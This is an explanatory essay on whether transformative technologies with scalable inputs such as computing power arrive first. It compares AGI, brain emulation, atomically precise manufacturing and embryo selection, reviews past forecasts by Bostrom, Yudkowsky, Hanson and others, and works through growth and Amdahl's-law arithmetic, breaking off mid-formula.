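# Scalable inputs and the order in which transformative technologies arrive

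## What does the claim say, and which technologies does it compare?

A *transformative technology* is one that changes the economy and human life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For several decades, people who study the long-term future have argued about a handful of candidates, none of them finished. Four come up repeatedly: general artificial intelligence (AI), the emulation of whole human brains on computers, manufacturing with atomic precision, and the biological enhancement of human intelligence. As of December 2026, AI is far ahead of the others, though some people expected a different order.

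According to one explanation, when several technologies could each transform the world, the one whose inputs scale best tends to arrive first. Progress in AI has drawn heavily on computing power and data, which companies can buy in bulk and use all at once. By contrast, brain emulation needs preserved tissue, microscopes and recordings from living animals, and atomically precise manufacturing needs experiments in which a researcher moves a few atoms at a time.

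### Inputs and bottlenecks

An *input* is anything a field must use to make progress, such as researchers, computing power, data, instruments, samples or time. An input is *scalable* if suppliers can multiply it quickly at a steady or falling price per unit and the field can use the extra units at the same time. Some inputs meet only one of these conditions. For example, a laboratory may easily hire ten more chemists but still have all ten waiting for the same reaction to finish.

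*Serial time* is the time taken by steps that must follow one another and that more money cannot shorten. Growing a two-hundred-year-old oak takes two hundred years, however much land and however many acorns someone buys. By contrast, someone who wants a million copies of a computer file can rent more machines, run them side by side and finish in a fraction of the time.

Most real projects include some steps that money can speed up and others that it can't. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 online essay written with help from an AI model, estimates that scanning a human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and that scanning it within three months would take roughly four times as many. More money can therefore speed up the imaging, but not the chemical preparation of the tissue, which takes at least several weeks regardless of the number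 of microscopes.

The claim is more exact than the slogan if it is stated in terms of a *bottleneck*, the input whose shortage limits progress while the others are in good supply. A field's speed depends on whether its bottleneck is scalable, and a field may have several scalable inputs without having that one. Computing power is an input to brain emulation too, yet Schons (2026) points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300, and there is still no good computer model of it. More chips would not help much, because nobody has the measurements needed to set the model's parameters.

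### The four technologies

**General AI**, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be a computer system able to do nearly any intellectual task that a person can. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of values that a computer adjusts automatically using huge collections of text, images and other data. To improve them, developers need *training compute* (the arithmetic operations used to train a model), data, electricity and better methods. Better methods bring *algorithmic progress*, which lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. Chips are the clearest case of a scalable input. The essay on emulation and the AI transition cites a forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would more than double in 2026, from the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100 processors to 40 million. But AI's inputs are not perfectly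 scalable, since a chip factory takes years to build and developers can't simply buy more good ideas.

**Whole brain emulation** would scan a particular brain's structure in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described it this way in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the first detailed roadmap for the field. An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

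Its makers need recordings of neurons firing in living animals and a *connectome*, a complete map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. To get the map, they usually cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice under an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one picture to the next. Much of this is *wet lab* work, meaning work with living material or chemicals rather than computation. Schons comes close to stating the general claim for this one field, writing that its time requirements are "dictated by chemistry and physics rather than compute power". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly in the field.

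**Atomically precise manufacturing** would build products by guiding reactive molecules to chosen positions and bonding them there. Its best-known proponent, the engineer Eric Drexler, compares it to a programmable "factory on a chip". His paper *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* describes large arrays of nanoscale devices that handle molecules much as a computer chip handles bits. Living cells are a partial precedent, since ribosomes build proteins by adding molecular units in a programmed sequence. Older writings call the idea molecular nanotechnology. "Nanotechnology" alone now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science, as Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, recorded after a conversation with Drexler.

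Open Philanthropy cites performance figures from Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, including more than a million molecular assembly operations a second for each device, and under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours) for a system to assemble a one-kilogram object. To reach this performance, researchers need instruments that can hold a molecule in place to within a fraction of an atom's width, reactions that work almost every time, and a sequence of intermediate machines leading from today's microscopes to a factory. The sequence is the contentious part. The critical essay *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* finds a "huge gap in the implementation pathway" and notes that proponents disagree about the route.

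**Biological enhancement of human intelligence** would raise people's abilities directly, for example by choosing or editing embryos. A crude form is already on sale. Nucleus Genomics screens embryos for hereditary diseases and offers predictions of traits that include intelligence, as CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). According to Radar Digital, in *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, a genetic model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, though the projection does not prove any real benefit and several organisations question its accuracy. Better predictions need genetic data from very large numbers of people, and that input may scale fairly well, but more data or money would not make children grow up faster. A child chosen as an embryo in 2026 will not be doing research before the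 late 2040s, and a programme of repeated selection over generations faces the same delay each time.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI came first because its inputs scale could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other two.

The most modest version of the claim is a historical *explanation* that AI pulled ahead because its bottlenecks were scalable, while those of brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing were not. To support it, a historian would need to show that AI's abilities rose as developers added computing power and data, and that the slower fields were stuck at steps that extra money did not shorten. The historian would also have to rule out more ordinary causes. AI has had vastly more money than brain emulation, which has fewer than 500 people working on it and would probably lag whatever its inputs were like. The causation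 could also run the other way, if investors bought computing power for AI because AI was already working.

A bolder version is the *regularity* that technologies with scalable inputs generally improve faster than technologies without them. The regularity could be false even if the explanation is right about AI. AI is a single data point, and a biased one, because its success is what made the idea attractive. Testing the regularity requires evidence from many technologies, including solar panels and chemical processes as well as computers. Researchers would also have to measure scalability separately from the speed of improvement. Otherwise the regularity would be a tautology, because any technology that improved quickly would be assumed to have scalable inputs.

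The claim can also be used as a *forecasting rule*, which ranks technologies that do not yet exist by how well their inputs scale and predicts that they will arrive in that order. Using the rule requires more than observing the regularity, because a forecaster has to know beforehand which input will be the bottleneck. In 2008 this was not obvious. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that brain emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed achievable by extrapolating existing technology, whereas AI had no clear measure of its distance from success. A forecaster who applied the rule that year would have had to guess correctly that AI lacked computing power and data. Only predictions recorded before the outcome was known can test the rule properly, and few exist.

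### Why the order matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason for caring about the sequence. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that a ban will probably not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people may be able to influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom used the term *differential technological development* for deliberately slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For instance, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens.

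Bostrom applied the idea to nanotechnology and superintelligence. His essay's account of nanotechnology centres on an assembler, a device that can build a wide range of structures to atomic precision from a design, raw chemicals and energy. The fear is that somebody will use one to make destructive self-copying machines before anyone has a defence. Superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is also dangerous, but Bostrom held that humanity must face its dangers sooner or later. If superintelligence came first, it could speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the period in which attackers have these machines and nobody can defend against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom therefore preferred to have superintelligence early. The main exception is the case where it matters that superintelligence grow out of uploaded human minds, which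 could justify developing nanotechnology first because it would make uploading much easier.

The argument assumes that superintelligence is about as dangerous if it arrives early as if it arrives late. Anyone who thinks more years of preparation would make it safer has a reason to want it later, whatever happens with nanotechnology. The order of the different routes to human-level AI also matters. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of systems built from the ground up, systems loosely modelled on the brain, and whole brain emulations.

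If the claim about inputs is even roughly right, it limits what differential development can achieve through good intentions alone. Anyone who wants emulation to arrive before AGI would have to change the supply of inputs, either by funding microscopes and tissue work on a far larger scale or by restricting access to chips. More funding can speed up the work only so much, because some steps have to happen in sequence.

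### Where things stand in December 2026

AI systems now write software, prove new theorems and sell as ordinary commercial products. The other three technologies are at very different stages.

For brain emulation, the best complete maps are of insects. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes a map of every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fruit fly. Tom's Hardware, in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, puts the count at over 166,000. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Emulation also requires more than a map. Schons describes a model of a fly's brain, published in 2024, that reproduces aspects of feeding and grooming but cannot fly, learn or court a mate. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, with error bars that could add another 20 to 50 years. Even that emulation would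 probably be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person's. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, also puts a human emulation a few decades away.

Atomically precise manufacturing still handles only a few atoms at a time. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies placed 18 carbon atoms in an X on a silicon surface, two atoms at a time, at four degrees above absolute zero. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes how colleagues at the same company removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence. Both results are real advances in control, but neither is close to producing a kilogram in three hours.

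Whether AI has arrived depends on the threshold. If a widely used, general-purpose product is enough, it has. If AI must match human experts in nearly all intellectual work, opinions differ. The essay on emulation and the AI transition forecast AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If AI must change the economy and human life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, it has not arrived yet, and the claim has to explain why AI is far ahead of the other technologies rather than why it arrived first.

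The threshold should at least be the same for every candidate. If having a product on the market is enough, embryo selection has arrived too, although nobody would say it has transformed anything. By the strictest test, none of the four has arrived, and the order would change only if AI stalled for decades or one of the others sped up enormously.

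## Which technology did forecasters expect first, and on what grounds?

Before 2010, few people tried to predict the order in which AI, brain emulation and nanotechnology would arrive, and many of those who did knew one another. Some expected nanotechnology first, others AI, and the economist Robin Hanson expected emulation and bet money on it. For the claim about inputs, their reasons matter more than their dates. Picking AI on a hunch doesn't support the claim, but a forecaster may have recognized which input would matter even if they picked the wrong technology.

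### Nanotechnology by 2010

In a 1999 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would wipe out humanity by default. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel's critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts, quotes the essay at length. Yudkowsky believed that Eric Drexler's estimate at the time was about 2013. He noted that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into the matching protein, and that atomic force probes could position single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. He thought that what was missing was mostly knowledge. If someone in the future could send back the design of the right protein, in a file of only about 100 kilobytes, he expected that the protein could assemble a device that led to nanotechnology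 overnight. He also remembered a graph on which the smallest material people could manipulate reached atomic size around 2035, but he set it aside because the scanning tunnelling microscope had already moved single atoms.

Drexler had reasoned from a trend of the same kind. In a 1993 *Wired* excerpt held in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he says that trends in miniaturisation point to remarkable results around 2015, when devices would have shrunk to the size of molecules and a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. But the trend came from chip-making, where manufacturers print ever finer patterns on silicon, and it was little help in predicting how soon anyone would learn to place molecules one by one. Chips kept improving for decades, but in 2026 CBN Nano Technologies was still placing carbon atoms two at a time.

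The fullest set of dates from this period is in an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a strategy document that uses "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. Each date assumes that work on the technology continued at its current pace and that none of the others came first. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, AI in 2020, the first contributions from people whose brains had been modified in childhood around 2030, and uploading (emulating a particular person) in 2040. He had recently brought the nanotechnology date forward from 2012 after reports of technical breakthroughs and announcements of massive investment.

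Those dates are for a world in which nobody intervenes, but Yudkowsky planned to. He thought military nanotechnology would probably kill most people on Earth, and wrote in the essay Garfinkel quotes that he "would really, really like the Singularity to arrive before nanotechnology". He therefore proposed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He considered this plausible because AI technologies were "easy" to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He thought it was "basically impossible" to get uploading before nanotechnology, because the gap was much larger and uploading technologies were considerably harder to accelerate.

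This is close to the claim about inputs, a quarter of a century early, but the input Yudkowsky had in mind was programmers. He planned to release the core of the AI as open-source software, let volunteers extend it, and start an industry whose firms would pay for the rest. He denied that a mind would come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". In a mailing-list message of September 1999, he explained that he had given the date 2020 because AI researchers would need until then to think their way out of a cardboard box if he wasn't running things. He thought AI was short of good ideas and expected to supply them himself.

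As late as 2005, a statement on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) predicted general-purpose molecular manufacturing within ten years. Its writers called themselves experts on advanced nanotechnology and declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

### AI when computers are fast enough

Other forecasters started from the price of computing. They estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, measured how fast computers were improving, and worked out when computers would match the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) sets out the whole calculation, using both Moravec's figure for the brain and a higher one.

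Bostrom got the higher figure, about 10¹⁷ operations a second, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. Moravec had earlier started from the retina, which detects edges in an image, a task engineers could already program robots to do. He used the computing such a program needs to work out how much each neuron in the retina must contribute, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. This gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1,000 per neuron.

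In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. To reach Moravec's figure, computer speed had to double about six times. That would happen in 2004 if each doubling took 12 months, or in 2008 if it took 18. The higher figure required about sixteen doublings, which would take until 2015 or 2024 at the same rates. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for such machines to reach people working on general AI.

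The hardware part of the forecast held up well. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate, but he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had only been outlining a case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

The computers arrived without the intelligence partly because the calculation covered only the speed needed to *run* something the size of a brain. It left out training compute, which adds up over weeks or months. Bostrom expected the machines to learn as a child does, from cameras, microphones and contact with adults, but he did not estimate how much compute this would take. He expected neuroscience to discover the brain's own learning rules, and offered fifteen years, or about 2012, as "a wild guess". He had little hope for backpropagation,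 a method that adjusts a network's values by working backwards from its errors. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that it did not scale well and required someone to supply detailed corrections. Today's language models learn by backpropagation, and supplying their corrections takes almost no human effort, because the model predicts the next word of an existing text and the prediction is checked against the actual word.

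Bostrom's paper makes better-supported claims about the past. It attributes the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s to a shortage of computing power, and quotes Moravec on the cause. Computers were getting cheaper, but budgets fell just as fast. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and by the 1990s many worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. As a result, leading AI programs ran at about a million instructions a second for decades, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. Once budgets could fall no further, cheaper chips gave researchers more computing power. Personal computers provided 10 million instructions a second in 1993 and over 100 million in 1997, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

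Bostrom made this bottleneck argument years before the AI boom. He identified the input in short supply, explained the shortage and predicted what would happen when it ended. The US government was paying $94 million for a computer only twice as fast as the record holder, and he concluded that even massive extra funding would bring only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term. But he recognized that brain-like computation was highly parallel, so many moderately fast processors could do the work of one very fast one. By 2000 he was recommending that forecasters consider how much computing a fixed sum would buy rather than how fast a single processor was.

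J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, got the order right without any such calculation. In *Nanotech and AI*, a post for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, Hall wrote that "real AI is about a decade off, and real nanotech a decade after that". The post is undated but probably from 2009, since Hall refers to the institute's first conference as twenty years in the past, and Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as its president in 2009 and 2010. That would put AI at around 2019 and nanotechnology at around 2029.

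Hall called the forecast a futurist's intuition, and nothing else in the post explains why AI should develop faster than nanotechnology. He stressed how alike the fields were. Both began with a powerful vision, attracted funding, and then filled up with people doing short-term work that did little for the vision. Hall thought each field would eventually achieve its vision by trying everything. In another Foresight Institute post, he said that AI, once it existed, would help nanotechnology because AI engineers could shorten the time between the first nanomachines in a laboratory and useful products. That explains why nanotechnology might follow AI fairly quickly, but not why AI would come first.

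### Emulation first

Hanson expected the next change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution to come from emulations, which he called "ems", and described the resulting economy in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He guessed that ems would appear within roughly a century, but thought they would come before human-level AI of the ordinary kind even if they took many centuries.

The first of Hanson's two main reasons was a survey. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and when he returned to one of the field's conferences in 2012, he asked himself and a few other veterans how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered in the past twenty years. They said about 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration (Hanson 2012, *AI Progress Estimate*). At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to other experts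 as he met them. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Hanson asked people to judge their field as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that they would not count only the parts that had gone well.

That precaution was sensible, but the answers suggest that people were not measuring the same thing. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that programs for satisfying constraints had been at or past human level for twenty years, but Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. Almost nobody reported acceleration in 2012 or 2013, but in 2015 and 2016 David Kelley, Kautz and Jeff Legault all reported it over the previous two to five years, when neural networks were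 taking over much of the field.

Larger samples gave much shorter times. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to several sets of answers. Hanson's own sample implied 372 years, while the full set of replies to a 2016 survey of AI experts implied 36. Replies from those with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142, which is longer, as Hanson would have expected, but still less than half his figure. Critics also objected that his method counts only the years that passed and ignores how quickly computing power grew during them.

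Hanson's other reason was that people seldom redesign complex systems from scratch. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes all contain many details that have adapted to one another, so adapting what exists takes far less work than starting again. Hanson argued that the human mind is one of the most intricate systems of this kind, and that the economy has in turn adapted to human minds. A technology that could copy most of the mind's detail would therefore have a strong advantage over one that had to reinvent it.

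Hanson made this argument while announcing a bet with Joshua Fox. They will settle it when machine intelligence at or above human level first routinely controls more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if AI closely based on emulations controls more of the mach
intelligence's computing power than other AI does, and otherwise Fox wins. The odds are even, and the loser pays what $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund at the time of the bet is worth at settlement. In doubtful cases, they agreed to consider whether the winning system is closer to a copy of the cell connections in one human brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals.

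Hanson later made a second bet on the same question, with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. By autumn 2024, 71 forecasters had answered Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and together they gave Hanson a 3% chance. Neither bet has a winner as of December 2026, but no one has a working emulation of even a worm, and today's leading AI systems are clearly closer to the algorithms published in journals than to emulations.

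In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He argued that every AI boom had produced amazing demonstrations, and that AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players, was no more of an outlier than earlier ones. He thought people should trust those who had been in the field long enough to list the simplifying assumptions behind each success. He also rejected Moravec's comparison with insects. Researchers had far more computing power than an insect has, but he thought they couldn't yet solve all the small, messy problems that an insect solves. In 2026 Hanson was still presenting the em scenario, in a Foresight Institute talk called *The Age of EM*.

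### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on their shared blog in 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. By the time of the debate, Yudkowsky expected AI to come first and to bring nanotechnology with it. According to Garfinkel, he suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once an AI had developed the necessary nanotechnology.

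Yudkowsky at first based his forecast on growth in computing power. In a message of November 1996, he assumed that the brain performed 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day 10¹². The gap is about seventeen doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each. After that, machines as able as human researchers would do the research. Their first doubling would take 18 months, but they would then think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months, then four and a half, and so on. The series adds up to three years, which gave him a date of about 2025. He conceded in the same message that the argument was implausible in such a simple form.

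By January 2001 Yudkowsky had given up that approach. He now reasoned that the brain needs so many neurons mainly because each one is so slow, at about 200 cycles a second. Even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power to run on parts that slow. A fast processor could do the same steps one after another, so he cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. He believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and he moved his best guess to 2008, with a range extending to 2020.

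In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky still held much the same view. Garfinkel quotes his typical scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has some deep insights and writes a program that can reprogram itself. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design can't be very long, because the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte. He also argued that a small change in design can matter enormously, because chimpanzees have brains built on nearly the same plan as ours and yet contribute nothing to science. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning the knowledge and data that a mind draws on.

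Garfinkel thinks that Hanson's side fits the following decade better, although Hanson wasn't imagining anything like modern neural networks either. That seems right, because Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would actually develop, and it developed through enormous amounts of computing power and text. However, Garfinkel admits to picking out Yudkowsky's less successful predictions, and the success of large models does not prove that a small program in a basement could never work.

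Hanson named the right inputs but expected the wrong technology, brain emulation, to arrive first. Part of the explanation is that emulation and AI both need computing power, so that input gave him no reason to favour either. He favoured emulation because he thought that intelligence consisted of a great many specialised tools, which programmers would have to build up slowly, whereas an emulation would copy a brain's entire stock at once. His argument for the value of copying this detail was good, but it assumed that the detail could only be copied from a brain. People had already written down a large part of what they know, and a language model can absorb that writing without anyone scanning a brain.

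### Had anyone stated the input argument?

By 2000, writers had published most parts of the argument that AI would come first because its bottleneck was something people could buy in bulk. Moravec and Bostrom had identified computing power as the bottleneck and explained that its supply depended on price and budgets. Yudkowsky had compared several technologies by how easily money could speed them up, and had concluded that AI would respond better than uploading. In 2008 Hanson added data to the list of inputs. But none of them combined these points into a prediction that AI would come first for this reason.

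Bostrom identified the right input but was not ranking AI against rival technologies. Yudkowsky ranked them, but he based his forecast on programmers and insight, and he later lowered his estimate of the computing needed. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge forecast in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, but he did not commit to a route. Vinge (2010) repeated the dates in *The Technological Singularity* and still allowed that people might create such minds or become them. The agreements among these forecasters cannot count as independent evidence, because Bostrom thanked Hanson and Sandberg for comments on his paper, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog.

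Yudkowsky's case is the most instructive for using the claim as a forecasting rule. He had something like the rule in 1999, and it gave him the right answer about AI and uploading but the wrong one about nanotechnology. Because companies and governments were announcing large investments in nanotechnology, he moved his expected date for it from 2012 to 2010. He assumed that money would speed up the work, but progress depended on experimental techniques that nobody yet knew how to buy.

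## How would scalable inputs make one technology arrive before another?

Money speeds up a field only if it buys more of whatever the field is short of. To use this to predict which of two technologies will arrive first, a forecaster needs some measurements, a little arithmetic and several assumptions, any of which may be false.

### What to measure

"Scalable" covers at least five properties, and an input can do well on some and badly on others. The most obvious is growth in the supply the field can use, which a forecaster can express as a factor per year. A small field can increase its supply by taking a larger share of a fixed total, but only until it has the whole total.

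Unit price matters because a field may push up the price of what it buys by spending more. Austan Goolsbee's 1998 paper *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* documents this for research in the United States. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase how much work scientists and engineers do. When the government spends more, a significant part of the money therefore goes to higher wages, and doubling the budget buys much less than twice the research. In contrast, the price of computing fell dramatically relative to wages at four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, according to data in Whitfill and Wu's 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

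The time one trial takes, from starting an experiment to learning enough to design the next, is separate from how much of the work people can do in parallel. If a design needs fifty rounds, each informed by the one before, it will take less than two months with one-day trials and fifty years with one-year trials.

The length of a trial depends on the task as well as on the technology. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites to show how quickly a program can learn in simulation. But many skills have no good simulator. The writer Tom Reed argues that AI can become a good general problem-solver only through "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines a related worry, that an AI would need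 millions of recorded examples of every job and that collecting them would take years or decades. It concludes that data shortages will slow AI down but won't stop its progress from accelerating.

It also helps if other industries already buy the input. Forecasters can measure this by those industries' share of the input's sales. If the share is large, supply grows whether or not anyone believes in the new technology, and the field starts with a large stock that it did not have to finance. For AI, video-game players paid for the early development of graphics processors. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates the contrast between an input that grows independently and one that needs a dedicated project. Computing power rises every year along a curve fitted to historical data, but brain scanning makes no progress until somebody launches a serious project,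 at a random date within the next thirty years.

### From a growth rate to a date

Suppose that a technology depends on a single input and arrives when the supply reaches some amount R. The present supply is S, and it grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is S × e^(gt). Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives the time to arrival:

t = ln(R/S) / g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. An input that grows fivefold each year has a g of 1.609, and one that grows by 30% has a g of 0.262.

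Suppose two hypothetical technologies each need a million times more of their input than exists today. Technology A's input multiplies by 5 each year, and technology B's by 1.3. Dividing the natural logarithm of a million (13.8) by that of each growth factor gives an arrival time of 8.6 years for A and 52.7 years for B. The difference in growth rates alone makes A arrive 44 years earlier.

A forecaster can badly misjudge the distance and still be right that A comes first. If A turns out to need ten times more than expected, it arrives only 1.4 years later, whereas the same mistake about B delays B by 8.8 years. But if A needs 10⁴⁰ times the present supply, it takes 57 years and arrives after B. The two arrive together if A needs a little less than 10³⁷ times the present supply. A's growth rate is about 6.1 times B's, so A comes first only as long as the number of tenfold increases it needs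 is less than 6.1 times the number B needs. The order therefore depends on R as well as g, so the fact that chips scale doesn't by itself show that AI had to come first.

Nobody can look up R for a technology that doesn't exist, but the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a way to reason without it. The essay assumes that a problem is solved when resources reach some threshold, which lies between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, and that each doubling of resources between x and y is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The chance of success by the time people have used z resources is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

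Combined with the arrival formula, this rule implies that each year of exponential growth in an input adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose we know only that A and B each need between one and a trillion times the present supply of their respective inputs. Each year then adds 5.8 percentage points to A's chance and slightly less than one point to B's. A is certain to arrive within about 17 years, while B could arrive at any time in the next 105. The probability that A comes first is about 92%.

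That is a good argument for betting on the technology with the faster-growing input, as long as the forecaster is equally ignorant about both. Anyone with a reason to think that A is vastly harder than B, as Hanson thought ordinary AI was vastly harder than emulation, should not accept the 92%. The rule also doesn't apply to impossible goals, and it fails when a project requires a large, predictable amount of routine work, because luck in the rest of the project can't bring the total work below that amount.

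The formula also treats the requirement R and the growth rate g as fixed, but in practice both change. If each year better methods halve the amount of input B needs, the effect is to add ln 2, or 0.693, to B's growth rate, and B arrives in 14.5 years instead of 52.7. A field whose input scales badly can therefore catch up by reducing how much of it is needed. Fast growth may also not last. If A's input grows fivefold a year for five years and then slows to B's rate because buyers have run out of money, A takes 27 years.

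Forecasters have used more elaborate versions of this calculation for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published an interactive model that estimates the compute needed for transformative AI, then projects algorithmic progress, investment and hardware to find when that requirement will be met. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the same model gives a probability of only about 35% even by 2070 when it uses growth forecasts from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

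### Steps that cannot run side by side

The arithmetic so far assumes that a field can use every extra unit of input. The standard reason for doubting this comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), arguing against machines built from many processors, estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which moved data around and had to run in sequence. Designers might halve that share on a specialised machine, but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Because of this sequential work, the machine would run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors they added.

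The paper contains no equations, but later writers turned its argument into what they call Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job is serial, and n workers divide the rest perfectly among themselves, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of a job is serial, ten workers finish it 5.3 times faster than one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times faster and a thousand 9.9 times faster. The speed-up can never exceed 10, because adding workers doesn't shorten the serial part. Cutting the serial part helps far more than adding workers does. In an example from *Parallel Performance Basics*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Systems, a program that is only 1% serial has a speed-up limit of 100, even with a million processor cores.

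The same reasoning applies whenever something speeds up only part of a job. The 2026 post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools have made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Progress also depends on the work of people other than engineers, compute for experiments, and larger training runs. Amdahl's formula predicts this overall speedup if engineering makes up roughly 35% to 45% of the whole job.

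Research teams also lose efficiency because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power that may be less than one. If the power is a half, a hundred times the effort produces ten times the progress. That loss is large, but unlike Amdahl's law, it sets no upper limit on how much extra effort can speed up progress.

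In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories, who had timing results from a machine with 1,024 processors, pointed out that Amdahl's pessimism about parallel machines depended on keeping the size of the job fixed. People who get a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem, and the serial part often grows much more slowly than the rest. Suppose a machine with 100 processors spends 10% of its time on serial work. A single processor would need 0.1 + 0.9 × 100, or 90.1, times as long to do the same job, so the speed-up is about 90 rather than 9.

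Both calculations are correct. Amdahl's gives the time needed to finish a particular job, while Gustafson's gives the size of the job that people can finish in a particular time. Gustafson's applies in fields where a larger job produces something better, as when developers train a bigger model on more text. Amdahl's applies where the goal is a fixed sequence of steps, such as building one machine in order to build the next, and there adding workers soon stops helping.

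### When one input can replace another

A field with plenty of one input and little of another may be stuck, or it may use the plentiful one to get around the shortage. Economists describe the whole range of cases with one formula, known as the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

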